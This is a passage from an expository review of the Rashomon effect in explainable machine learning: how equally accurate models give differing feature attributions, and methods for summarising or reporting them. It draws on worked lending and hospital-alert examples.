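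A validation study provides much weaker support for using a model when the model's reason decides what happens next. The study measures whether the model correctly predicted that patients would deteriorate, and the result is the same whichever feature the model lists first. It doesn't test whether that feature leads the doctor to the right problem. A hospital that wants staff to use the list to choose tests would have to validate the list too, for example by checking how often the top feature matched the problem that doctors eventually found.

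Explanations might also reveal that a model has learned something absurd, which could go unnoticed in an accuracy figure from another hospital. The review of heart surgery lists this as a benefit in team meetings, where there is time to discuss a case. The *JAMA* trial suggests that individual clinicians don't reliably notice such faults, even when the explanation points to the wrong part of the X-ray. Developers and hospitals therefore need to look for them before they turn on the alerts.

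## Methods for summarising explanations across many models

To find out whether the reasons for a decision depend on an arbitrary choice of model, a lender or hospital has to collect other equally accurate models, explain each one and interpret the results. With 100 models and 20 features, this produces 2,000 attributions per person. Some methods reduce these to a range, a distribution, a few contrasting models or a list of statements that hold for every model. Developers can also group features or deploy a different model.

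### Collecting the models

The number of models kept depends on the tolerance. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models of six kinds to predict Californian house prices and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the lowest. Only 16 remained, all boosted trees. The same tolerance on wine ratings left 27 models of two kinds. A very small tolerance can leave too few models to compare, and Apicella and colleagues had to omit points from their graphs where fewer than two networks qualified.

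The easiest way to collect models is to retrain with new seeds or resampled data. This works for any kind of model and yields models the developer could have ended up with, but it finds only those that the training procedure tends to produce. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, note that retraining on resampled data misses many good decision trees.

A sampler instead searches for other models within the tolerance of a good one. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, AISTATS 2026) presents a sampler that accepts any kind of model and any loss. It searches with ε-subgradients, a generalisation of slopes that allows an error of up to ε, and aims to return a small set of models with different attributions. On one artificial task and five real datasets, it found at least a comparable range of explanations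 with up to about 100 times fewer models than exhaustive methods. The conference site lists the same abstract under a second title, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, so both titles appear to describe one sampler. Because the sampler looks for contrasting models, its output can show how far explanations differ but not how often.

For small decision trees, a computer can list nearly every good model. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, scores a tree by its errors plus a penalty for each leaf, and sets a limit such as 3% above the best score. At each possible split, it quickly completes the tree on both sides and drops the split if the resulting score exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it repeats the search on each side. If the quick completion is poor, PRAXIS can drop a split that leads to a good tree, but this was rare. On the 22 datasets where the researchers could check,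 PRAXIS found at least 98% of the good trees on average.

The table compares four algorithms on credit data with 30,000 people and 225 yes-or-no features, for trees up to five levels deep.

| Algorithm | Trees it is designed to find | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAXIS | Nearly all good trees | 26 seconds | 0.25 GB |
| RESPLIT | An approximate set | 39 minutes | 4.4 GB |
| SORTeD | All good trees | 18 hours | 14.3 GB |
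| TreeFARMS | All good trees | Did not finish | Limit was 90 hours and 200 GB |

These algorithms score trees on the training data, so some trees may do worse on new applicants. The lists can also be very long. On two of the datasets, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than RESPLIT's best tree.

Before summarising a collection, a developer should check that the explanations differ because the models do. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of models with different leading SHAP features, shifted each leading feature, and checked whether each model responded more to its own leading feature than the other model did. On house prices, 76% of pairs failed this test, as did 66% on wine. The researchers suggest that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method. That may be too strong, because their test measures how a prediction responds near the case's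 own values, while SHAP compares the case with a reference population. A feature can therefore have a large attribution even if a modest shift in it doesn't change the prediction.

### Ranges and distributions of importance

*Model class reliance* gives the least and the most that any good model relies on a feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines a single model's reliance as

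$$\text{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ after scrambling the feature}}{\text{loss of } f}$$

and model class reliance as the range from the smallest to the largest MR in the Rashomon set. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference.

In the earlier example with income and payment history, reliance on income is 1.5 for the equal-weights model, 2.9 for the income-only model and 1.0 for the history-only model. At a correlation of 0.95, reliance on income ranges from about 1.0 to 2.9 across all models within a tolerance of 0.025. If the features were uncorrelated, it would range from about 1.3 to 1.6. A lender's claim that every accurate model must use income would therefore hold in the uncorrelated case but not in the correlated one.

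The same paper uses the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The researchers couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they looked at models that predicted its scores well. They found that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

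Finding the smallest and largest reliance is an optimisation problem. The paper solves it for linear regression and some more flexible models, but describes it as open for neural networks.

Separate ranges also hide trade-offs between features. In our example, both features have a range of 1.0 to 2.9, which doesn't show that every good model needs at least one of them. A *variable importance cloud*, introduced by Dong and Rudin in 2020, shows these trade-offs by plotting each model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. Our three models are at (1.5, 1.5), (2.9, 1.0) and (1.0, 2.9), and no good model is anywhere near (1.0, 1.0). With 20 features, though, nobody can view the whole cloud at once.

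Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, replace scrambling with a Shapley value called SAGE, which divides up the model's reduction in loss instead of one person's score. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression and estimate the uncertainty of its coefficients.
2. Draw new coefficients at random around the fitted ones. Discard any model whose loss is more than 5% above the lowest, and keep about 350 of the rest.
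3. Compute every feature's SAGE value for each model on test data.
4. Combine the values with the statistics of meta-analysis, which researchers normally use to pool separate studies. This gives each feature an average importance and a range that should contain the value from a new good model 95% of the time.

They applied it to 20,000 intensive care patients, using 21 features to predict 24-hour mortality. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked 14th by average SHAP value in the best model and 13th by average importance across the 350 models. But its importance varied widely, and it ranked in the top seven in 19 models. Someone who saw only the best model, or only the average, would have missed these 19. For the five lowest-ranked features, the range of importance included zero, so their overall importance was not statistically significant.

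The 5% tolerance seems too generous here. To generate models spanning the full tolerance, the researchers had to let coefficients vary more than four times as much as sampling error would explain. With 17,000 patients in the training data, a developer would have good reason to reject some of those models. The average also depends on how the researchers sampled the models, since a different sampling scheme would produce a different mix.

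Correlated features also complicate the reading of negative SAGE values, which normally mean that a feature makes predictions worse. Ning and colleagues dropped the minus sign for the 11 features that other features could predict fairly well, because they hypothesised that large negative values were artefacts of correlation. If the hypothesis is wrong, features that worsen predictions will look important.

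Both kinds of cloud are built from one dataset, but a different sample of patients would give a different set of good models. The *Rashomon importance distribution* deals with this by resampling the data many times. Rudin and colleagues describe a method that finds the Rashomon set for each resample, measures a feature's importance in every model and combines the results into one distribution. They report that it identifies the features that generated the data more accurately than other approaches. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each resample needs its own search for good models.

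None of this helps if the data lack a relevant variable, as when the kidney disease data had no record of diabetes. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) addresses variable importance in such cases. The running time of its method also depends on the algorithm that finds the Rashomon set.

### Picking out the most different models

A clinician may learn more from three contrasting models than from a distribution over 350. In *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm, Rashomon_DETECT, to choose contrasting models. It needs a collection of trained models, a tolerance and the number of models to pick. It starts with the best model, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most on average from those already chosen.

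The algorithm compares models by their *profiles*. A model's profile for age, for example, shows its average prediction as we set everyone's age to 20, then 21, and so on. Kobylińska and colleagues measure the difference between two profiles *g₁* and *g₂* over a range from *a* to *b* with the *profile disparity index*:

$$\text{PDI}=\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sgn} g_1'(z)\neq \operatorname{sgn} g_2'(z)\bigr]\,dz$$

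This measure is the share of the range over which the two profiles don't move in the same direction. It is 0 if both always rise and 1 if they always move in opposite directions.

The method was developed for hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal blood disorder that causes extreme inflammation. The data covered 19 features for 101 adult patients, and the task was to predict who would survive six months. The best model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.81. Nine other models scored above 0.77, and the algorithm selected two of these, both boosted trees, to use alongside the random forest.

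The three models differed most on platelet count and on APTT, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. All three predicted poorer survival when platelet counts were below 20 billion per litre. Above that, the random forest's profile soon flattened, while the boosted trees' predictions continued to vary with the count. The boosted trees predicted 70–80% survival for patients with a normal clotting time and less than 60% when it was above 40 seconds. The researchers thought this made good medical sense, and preferred how the boosted trees handled clotting time even though the random forest had the higher AUROC.

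The sample was too small to measure the models' performance precisely. Even if all 101 patients had been in the test set, the AUROC would have had a standard error of about 0.04, as large as the gap between the best model and the cut-off. Some models could therefore be considerably worse than others, even though the data could not distinguish them.

The index also treats a flat profile as different from a rising one. In our example, the history-only model's score rises with payment history and the income-only model's doesn't change, so their PDI for payment history is 1, the same as if the scores moved in opposite directions. This may explain part of the difference on platelets. But models with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) have a PDI of 0 for both features, even though our applicant's attributions change from (−1.0, −0.9) to (−1.8, −0.18). Kobylińska and colleagues acknowledge that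 no single measure works best everywhere, and their algorithm can use others.

### Keeping only what every good model supports

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) report only statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. For each person, they first check whether all the models put the score on the same side of the average. They then keep the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model, and rank one feature above another only if every model does. The result is a *partial order*, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

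For linear regression, this doesn't require collecting any models. Each statement depends on a weighted sum of the coefficients, *aᵀw*. If *w\** is the best set of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the sum ranges over

$$a^\top w^*\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon\,a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a}$$

within a tolerance ε.

For our refused applicant, income's attribution is −2 times its weight, so *a* is (−2, 0). With a tolerance of 0.025, income's attribution ranges from −2.01 to +0.01, and payment history's ranges from −1.81 to +0.01. Neither attribution has a certain sign, so the partial order is empty. Every model within the tolerance still refuses the applicant, because the score stays between −2.22 and −1.58, below the cut-off of −1. The table shows how large the tolerance can get before each statement fails.

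| Statement about the applicant | True of every good model up to a tolerance of |
|---|---|
| The lender refuses the application | 0.197 |
| Income and payment history both lowered the score | 0.024 |
| Income lowered the score more than payment history did | 0.00007 |

The order of the two reasons is therefore almost useless as a statement about good models in general, and whether the claim that both features counted against the applicant holds depends on a small difference in tolerance. Laberge and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance by plotting how many statements still hold as it increases, and stopping near a bend in the curve. But this lets the desire to have something to report influence which models count as good. It would be safer to base the tolerance on how precisely the developer can measure performance.

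Their results on real data look more encouraging. In all the good models, low overall quality and a small ground floor were the most important reasons for the low price of the cheapest of 1,446 houses. The researchers left the lack of a garage out of the order of importance because some models gave it a positive attribution. But they had first dropped one feature from each highly correlated pair, which removes much of the disagreement a lender would face.

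The researchers also applied the method to random forests that predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. For one woman with a low prediction, gender had almost no influence in any of these forests. The researchers suggest that a company could use such a result in court to show that none of its models relied on gender. That claim is too strong, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, and their agreement is weak evidence about boosted trees or neural networks.

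If a summary includes only statements that hold for every model, one model in 1,000 can remove a statement. A majority rule is less strict, but it can produce circular rankings. If three models rank features A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two out of three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

If the deployed model is in the Rashomon set, every surviving statement is true of it, but those statements can omit the model's main reason for a decision. For example, a lender using the income-only model would have nothing to report about our applicant at a tolerance of 0.025, even though income was the only reason for the refusal.

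### What an average describes

Averaging attributions always gives a complete list. For our applicant, the average of the income-only explanation (−2, 0) and the history-only explanation (0, −1.8) is (−1, −0.9). If the lender uses the income-only model, the −0.9 is false because payment history didn't affect the score. If it uses the history-only model, the −1 for income is false for the same reason. The average describes a model with equal weights, which the lender isn't using.

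Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the sizes of SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models while leaving the deployed model unchanged. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, correlated features swapped places 3.7% of the time with this method, down from 18.7%. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the reduction to below 1% that they advertise.

They also give a formula for the number of models needed. If the gap between two features' importance has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models, the number is

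$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If the average gap between two features' scores is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough to put their averages in the right order about 95% of the time. But if the gaps are normally distributed, about 31% of individual models would rank the two features in the opposite order. A stable average can therefore hide frequent disagreement, and the deployed model may be one that disagrees with the average.

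Laberge and colleagues show how averaging explanations can mislead, using a simulation where two features were equally important by design. Four of five neural networks gave more weight to the same feature, and so did the average. The fifth network favoured the other feature and had the second-lowest test error of the five.

### Grouping correlated features

If income and payment history carry much the same information, the lender could report a single combined attribution for both. This is −2 under the income-only model and −1.8 under the history-only model, so two explanations that had nothing in common now nearly match.

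The match is less impressive than it looks because income and payment history are the only features in this small example, so their combined attribution is just the gap between the applicant's score and the average. A lender who reported it would tell the applicant only that the score was low. In a model with more features, a group's attribution can be informative but, as in the earlier credit examples, it doesn't identify what to correct.

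Grouping can also hide a contradiction. With weights of (1.2, −0.2), the combined attribution of −2.04 looks normal even though a poor payment history raises the model's score. Grouping works less well for people whose features diverge, because two models can give them different totals and even different decisions.

Someone also has to choose the groups. A developer might group features with a correlation above 0.8 or use categories that customers understand, and the two approaches can produce different leading reasons. Grouping doesn't resolve disagreements between models that rely on different groups.

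### Deploying an ensemble

An average of explanations is faithful when the lender deploys the average of the models. An *ensemble* that averages the scores of the income-only and history-only models has weights of (0.5, 0.5). Its attributions for our applicant are exactly (−1, −0.9), and its error is lower than either model's. In Laberge and colleagues' simulation, the average of the five neural networks also predicted better than any single network.

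Shapley values are linear in the model, so the average of the models' separate explanations is the ensemble's explanation, provided the lender explains the same quantity that it averages. If it averages probabilities but explains the log odds, the two explanations will differ, and it would have to compute SHAP values for the ensemble directly.

Averaging an attribution over 25 models trained independently with different seeds cuts the standard deviation due to the seed to a fifth. It does not remove variation from the training data if all 25 models are trained on the same loans, or from the choice of model class if they are all boosted trees. Nearly equal reasons can also still change order. Our applicant's attributions of −1.0 and −0.9 could easily swap places when the lender trains its next ensemble.

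An ensemble also takes more computation to run and is harder to inspect. If 25 boosted models each contain 100 trees, the ensemble has 2,500 trees. SHAP can summarise their effect on one applicant, but nobody can read them all to check how the ensemble would treat others.

### Choosing one interpretable model

Rudin and colleagues argue that developers should usually deploy a model simple enough to read. An applicant could then see the whole calculation, such as the points lost for each late payment, and nobody would need a separate method to estimate the reasons.

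Their argument that this needn't reduce accuracy relies on the Rashomon set being large. Suppose every complex model has a simple model that gives similar predictions. If there are many accurate complex models and their predictions differ widely, many different simple models must approximate them, and some of these will be accurate too. Rashomon sets tend to be large when outcomes are noisy, so the argument suits loan default and many clinical predictions.

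On the FICO loan data, the two-layer model with the highest AUROC is interpretable. The additive model without interactions is also interpretable, since it is a points table with only 11 features. It took around three seconds to fit, and its AUROC of 0.790 was about the same as that of boosted trees. Rudin and colleagues, who developed many of these methods, don't claim that simple models are always sufficient. They accept complex models where no practical interpretable one exists, and note that there can be very few good models when the process is complicated and has little noise.

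The house-price comparison by Spieker and colleagues may be such a case, since boosted trees did much better than linear models, random forests or neural networks. But it didn't include the modern interpretable methods that Rudin and colleagues recommend, so it doesn't show that those would have failed.

A simple model's reasons are easy to see, but another equally accurate model can give different ones. In our example, the income-only and history-only models are the simplest and still disagree. PRAXIS's million-tree collections show the same problem on real data. Rudin and colleagues see having many good models as an advantage, because experts can browse them and pick one that fits their knowledge. One of their tools displays the 1,365 best small trees for a dataset on reoffending. But a lender could use the same tool to pick the model with the most convenient reasons.

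### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Single case or population | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model class reliance | What is the least and most that a good model relies on this feature? | Population | Low for linear regression; unsolved for neural networks | Hides trade-offs between features |
| Variable importance cloud | Which combinations of reliance occur among good models? | Population | Needs a large sample of good models | Hard to view with many features |
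| Shapley variable importance cloud | How important is a feature on average, and how much does that vary? | Population | SAGE values for about 350 models | Average depends on how the models were sampled |
| Rashomon importance distribution | Does importance hold up across good models and new samples of data? | Population | Very high: a new search for each resample | Practical only where the search is fast |
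| Rashomon_DETECT | Which good models behave most differently? | Population | Low once the models exist | Depends on the measure of difference |
| Consensus | What is true of every good model? | Single case | Low for linear regression; about an hour for 1,000 trees and 2,000 people | Can omit the deployed model's main reason |
| Averaged attributions | What reasons does this training method give on average? | Either | 25 or more models | May describe no model in use |
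| Grouped features | Which broad kind of information mattered? | Either | Little extra | Doesn't identify what to correct |
| Deployed ensemble | Why did the ensemble give this score? | Either | Every member must run for each decision | Another ensemble may give different reasons |
| One interpretable model | How does this model reach its scores? | Either | Seconds to minutes for many datasets | Equally simple models can give other reasons |

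## When to give more than one explanation, and to whom

Whether someone should see more than one model's reasons depends on what they want to know. An applicant who asks why the bank refused them needs one model's reasons, while a researcher who asks what causes a disease needs to know how much the reasons vary across many models.

### Matching the explanation to the question

An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" is asking about one past decision, so the answer should come from the deployed model alone. The lender should also say that these reasons explain only this refusal, that a later model may weigh the same record differently, and that the list is not advice. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which compared explanations from models that predict actions in traffic, recommends nearly the opposite, that we stop asking why a particular model made a prediction and ask what reasons a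 good model could have. That question is useful to a developer who is deciding how far to trust an explanation, but it doesn't address why this applicant was refused.

An applicant who asks "What should I change?" is asking about a future decision, which another model may make. So the lender should test its advice on near-equivalent models and on the current model's replacement, if there is one. Advice that must work for many models is often a range, such as "use less than 25% of your credit limit". People also seem to understand ranges better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw a model's predictions with no explanation, with feature importance scores, with a single change that would reverse the prediction, or with a range of such changes. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated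 trust.

The question "What drives this disease?" is about the world, so researchers should report the range of answers that good models give. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives a credit example with a known answer. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four independent features, trained five kinds of model that all had low error, and computed SHAP values. The table compares the true average size of each feature's attribution, in credit score points, with the models' estimates.

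| Feature | True value | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | 37.5 | 35.6–41.8 |
| Length of credit history | 31.25 | 27.7–35.4 |
| Use of available credit | 25 | 22.6–24.0 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.1–25.4 |

All five models correctly rank inquiries first and credit history second. Two of them reverse the last two features, so a researcher should report those as roughly tied. Every model underestimated the value for use of available credit, so the true value is above the whole range. A range across models can therefore miss the true value, and it is not a confidence interval.

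### A procedure for checking an explanation

The following steps combine methods that researchers have used separately. No study has tested whether the whole sequence leads to better decisions.

1. Fix the deployed model. Record its version, the reference population, and whether the attributions explain a probability or log odds, because changing any of these can change the reasons.
2. Remove run-to-run variation. Compute the attributions exactly, or increase the number of samples until repeated runs give the same top reasons with the same signs.
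3. Collect near-equivalent models. Retrain with new seeds and resampled data, add any other kinds of model that the developer seriously considered, and drop those that perform clearly worse. Explain them all with the same reference people.
4. Compare the models on this case. Count how many reach the same decision, how many keep each of the deployed model's top reasons, and how many reverse a reason's sign.
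5. Choose what to give, as in the table below.

| Result of the comparison | What to give |
|---|---|
| Nearly all models share the top reasons and their signs | One explanation |
| The reasons are stable but their order is not | One explanation, with a note that the order is unreliable |
| A reason often gives way to a closely related feature | The specific reason, together with the group it belongs to |
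| Models give reasons of quite different kinds | Several explanations for people who can investigate them; for an applicant, still only the deployed model's |
| Models disagree about the decision, or often reverse the sign of a main reason | Human review |

"Nearly all" and "often" need numerical definitions, but no experiment has established what the numbers should be. The values below are examples, and the people named should have to defend the values they choose.

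| Choice | Example | Who should justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs that must give the same top three | 19 of 20 | The developer |
| Gap in performance that excludes a model | Two standard errors on test data | The developer, to an independent validator |
| Models that must keep a reason for it to count as stable | 90% | The head of lending or the clinical lead |
| Models that may reverse its sign | 5% | The head of lending or the clinical lead |
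| Models that must reach the same decision | 95% | Whoever is accountable for wrong decisions |

The right values depend on how people use the reasons. A hospital where doctors choose tests based on the listed reasons has grounds for a stricter standard than one where doctors fully examine every patient who triggers an alert.

Comparing more models gives a more precise estimate of how often they agree. If 90% of models keep a reason, the standard error of that figure is about 7 percentage points with 20 models and 3 points with 100. If none of 60 models reverses a sign, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 5%. These calculations assume that the models come from independent runs of the developer's own training process, not from a search for contrasting models.

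### A refused applicant

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender's boosted trees estimate an applicant's risk of default at 23%, and the lender refuses anybody above 20%. The lender compares the applicant with 500 people who only just passed, whose average risk is 18%, so the attributions add up to 5 percentage points. It computes the attributions exactly for this fixed group and confirms that another 500 such people would give the same top three. It then collects 100 near-equivalent models, of which 96 also refuse the applicant.

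| Feature | Attribution in the deployed model (points) | Models with it among the top three reasons for refusal | Models in which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | +3.0 | 97% | 0% |
| Payments 60 days late | +1.5 | 58% | 0% |
| Recent inquiries | +0.5 | 91% | 2% |
| Payments 30 days late | +0.3 | 39% | 1% |
| Age of oldest account | −0.3 | 15% | 60% |

With the example thresholds, the decision is stable enough not to need review, and so are the reasons about credit use and inquiries. The reason about payments 60 days late fails the test because 42 models leave it out of the top three. But 95 of the 100 models include at least one of the two late-payment features, so late payments as a group are stable. The age of the oldest account has no reliable direction, but this doesn't affect the notice because account age isn't among the deployed model's reasons.

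The notice should give three reasons: high use of credit limits, late payments (mainly those 60 days late), and recent inquiries. Naming the 60-day payments makes the reason specific, as the law requires, and lets the applicant check that entry for mistakes. The loan officer's file should also record that other good models often use the 30-day payments instead, so that if the applicant disputes one late payment, the officer knows to check the others.

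Advice to applicants needs a separate test. Suppose an applicant is using 85% of their credit limit. Cutting this to 40% would lower the deployed model's risk estimate to 19.5%, but only 54 of the 100 models would then approve the loan, compared with 93 at 25%. Advising the applicant to get below 25% is therefore much safer than advising 40%, provided the lender has checked that the deployed model approves the applicant throughout that range.

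The lender can also test its advice on past data. It can take last year's refused applicants, work out which changes would have got them approved under last year's model, and run the changed records through this year's model. If this year's model still refuses most of them, the lender should ask for larger changes or stop giving such advice. This test captures some of the effect that changes in the economy or the lender's policy have on the next model, which near-equivalent models trained on old data can't reveal.

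### A patient with a high predicted risk

The hospital patient in the earlier example has a 30% predicted risk of dying, fast breathing and a low platelet count. Suppose the deployed model's top three factors are respiratory rate, platelet count and heart rate, in that order, and the hospital raises an alert at 15%. The hospital compares 100 near-equivalent models. All would raise the alert, and most predict a risk between 22% and 39%. Respiratory rate is the leading factor in 54 models and platelet count in 43, but both are in the top three in 95, and neither lowers the predicted risk in any model.

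Here the set of factors is stable, but their order is not. The alert should list the three factors without ranking them, note that their order is unreliable, and show the range of predicted risks. This remains faithful to the deployed model because it omits only the ranking. A doctor who reads it has less reason to order only a chest X-ray. The ward still needs a rule about examining the whole patient because even a stable list may omit the problem, as the case of the infected wound showed.

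For another patient, the deployed model predicts a risk of 16%, and 30 of the 100 models predict less than 15%. Two models chosen at random would disagree about the alert 42% of the time. The alert already prompts a clinician to review the patient, so referral to a person adds nothing unless the alert also warns that the estimate is uncertain. A patient at 14% is more worrying, because many good models would raise an alert but the deployed one doesn't. Without an alert, no one sees an explanation or learns that the models disagree. The hospital should therefore also run the check on patients just below the threshold, and a lender should do the same for applicants it only just accepts.

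A research team might use the same 100 models to study whether low platelets contribute to deaths. It should then report platelet count's highest and lowest ranks across the models and repeat the comparison on new samples of patients. It would still need separate evidence of causation.

### How people react to several models

Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) came close to testing what happens when people see reasons from several near-equivalent models. For each of three tasks, Tsuchiya and Baba trained a random forest and kept the 30 to 36 trees that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right. Participants predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. They first answered alone, then saw the predictions of one, three or five trees, each with a short text about its top three SHAP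 features, and answered again.

In two of the tasks, three trees helped people more than a single tree did. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three trees and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of trees made no significant difference for reoffending. Five trees were not significantly better than one in any task, but each group had only 26 to 32 people, so this doesn't establish that five are worse than three.

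Agreement between the trees had a large effect. The table gives the average share of cases in which people who first had the right answer kept it after seeing three trees whose majority was wrong.

| Task | All three trees agreed | Two trees against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single disagreeing tree therefore made people much less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less likely to accept correct advice. When five trees split three to two, people's second answers were not significantly more accurate than their first in any task, and their confidence fell in two of the three tasks. These cases were probably also harder, since good models disagreed about them.

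The trees differed in their predictions as well as their reasons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing different reasons for the same decision. Participants could also have done better by following the majority prediction, without learning anything from the reasons. Li argues for giving a set of explanations, but the supporting evidence concerns predictive accuracy and the quality of the explanations, not the decisions of people who read them.

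Other experiments suggest caution about telling people that models agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that combined an AI assessment of photos with one of the car's specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but people followed it more when they could see that the assessments agreed. A note that "100 models gave the same reason" could likewise make a loan officer more likely to follow a model's advice, even though it is no evidence that the applicant will default. Stability notes should therefore appear only when reasons are unstable.

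Longer explanations can have drawbacks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment in which 100 people responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. It also describes a study that found no significant difference in performance between people given a little information and people given a lot. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in a wrong prediction when the model gave more explanation for it. Three lists of plausible reasons could make a bad refusal more convincing than one list would.

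Simply telling people that other good models exist seems to do little harm to trust. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 358 US adults to rate the fairness of an AI system before and after learning that an equally good model would decide some cases differently. Each participant considered one of eight uses, such as tumour detection or tax audits. On a scale from −3 to 3, average ratings of the system's outcomes fell by only 0.12, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13.

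This is only partly reassuring for a lender. None of the eight uses was a loan, participants saw no explanations, and nobody learned that their own result depended on the choice of model. Meyer and colleagues expect that people who did learn this would rate the system as less fair.

### When to refer a case to a person

Meyer and colleagues repeatedly asked the same participants to choose between two ways of settling a disagreement between good models. Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, more than any other option, and a random choice in only 27.9%. They also disliked the usual practice of using the original model regardless.

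Whether an organisation can follow this preference depends on how often its models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested groups of five medical image networks that made a prediction only if all five agreed and left the other images to clinicians. All five agreed on 99% of blood cell images with one network design, but on only 71% of breast ultrasound images with another, so clinicians would have had to review the remaining 29%. Two separate groups of five never gave different answers when both made a prediction. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, as some of the weakest ultrasound networks agreed because they made the same mistakes.

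That experiment concerned predictions. A lender that sent every applicant with unstable reasons to a reviewer would have far more cases to review, since reasons changed much more often than decisions in Brunet and colleagues' experiments. A reviewer also can't decide which of two accurate models has the "right" reason. It makes more sense to reserve review for cases where good models disagree about the decision, or where a main reason keeps changing direction and the lender would struggle to defend it. Meyer and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to reduce the disagreements and sending reviewers only those that remain.

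A reviewer also needs information that the models lack, such as recent payslips or a physical examination. A loan officer with only the same record and score can do little more than choose between the models. Some applicants need review even when every model agrees. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, argue that structural biases can lead all the good models to treat some qualified people as inherently risky. They also point out that methods for sampling good models can miss equally useful alternatives. Applicants should therefore be able to request a review themselves, whether or not the lender's models disagree.

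### Cherry-picking and delay

The procedure gives a lender new ways to choose convenient reasons. The lender could widen the tolerance until some model produces the reason the lender prefers, or narrow it until the remaining models all agree. To prevent this, the lender should write down its thresholds before looking at any explanations, keep a record of every model it trained, and let an independent validator repeat the check.

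Comparing explanations from many models is fast enough for loan refusal notices but too slow for many bedside alerts. In the slow experiment by Hwang and colleagues, each explanation took roughly ten seconds, so explaining one person under 100 such models would take about 16 minutes. A hospital can run the comparison in advance on past patients, find out for which kinds of patient the reasons vary between models, and attach a standing warning to alerts for those patients. This is less precise, because a new patient may not resemble the past ones.

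A small lender may also be unable to afford training 100 models. Ten retrained models would still be enough to reveal a reason that changes half the time, but not to distinguish a reason that appears in 90% of models from one that appears in 75%.

### What each audience should receive

| Audience | What to give | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | The deployed model's reasons and their scope; separately, changes that work under several models | One user study supports giving ranges of changes; the scope statement is untested |
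| Loan officers | The applicant's reasons, a note on any unstable ones, and a flag if good models disagree about the decision | Partly tested: one dissenting model reduced blind agreement among laypeople, but also made them miss correct advice |
| Clinicians | The stable factors, unranked if their order is unreliable, and the range of predicted risks | Inferred; no trial has compared reasons from near-equivalent models |
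| Patients | What the clinician found on examination, and the range of risks if it could affect their choice | Inferred |
| Model validators | Every model's results, including rejected models, with rates of changed reasons and reversed signs | Researchers have tested the measures on real data, but not whether validators make better decisions with them |
| Researchers | The range of importance across models and samples, with separate evidence about causes | Tested in simulations, where agreement between models went with more accurate rankings |

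Patients get less detail about the model than clinicians do because a patient could easily mistake an attribution for the cause of their illness. A patient who wants to see the model's factors should still be able to, with a clinician there to explain them.

### What current guidance recommends

Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the whole SHAP process and reporting the distribution of results, rather than presenting a single run as *the* explanation, because results can vary between runs. In their neural network for the Give Me Some Credit data, the feature that ranked first on average over five runs came first in only about 70% of them. The distribution is useful to a validator, but for an applicant it would be better to remove the sampling noise than to describe it, because the noise has nothing to do with why the lender refused them. Hwang and colleagues leave how to communicate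 this variation to non-experts for future work.

Clinical advice focuses on explaining the chosen model. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, recommend selecting the best model first and then explaining it with SHAP or a similar method. They also recommend testing stability by repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resamples of the data or with several random seeds. A model fails the test if its most influential features change rank substantially or their effects are inconsistent in direction.

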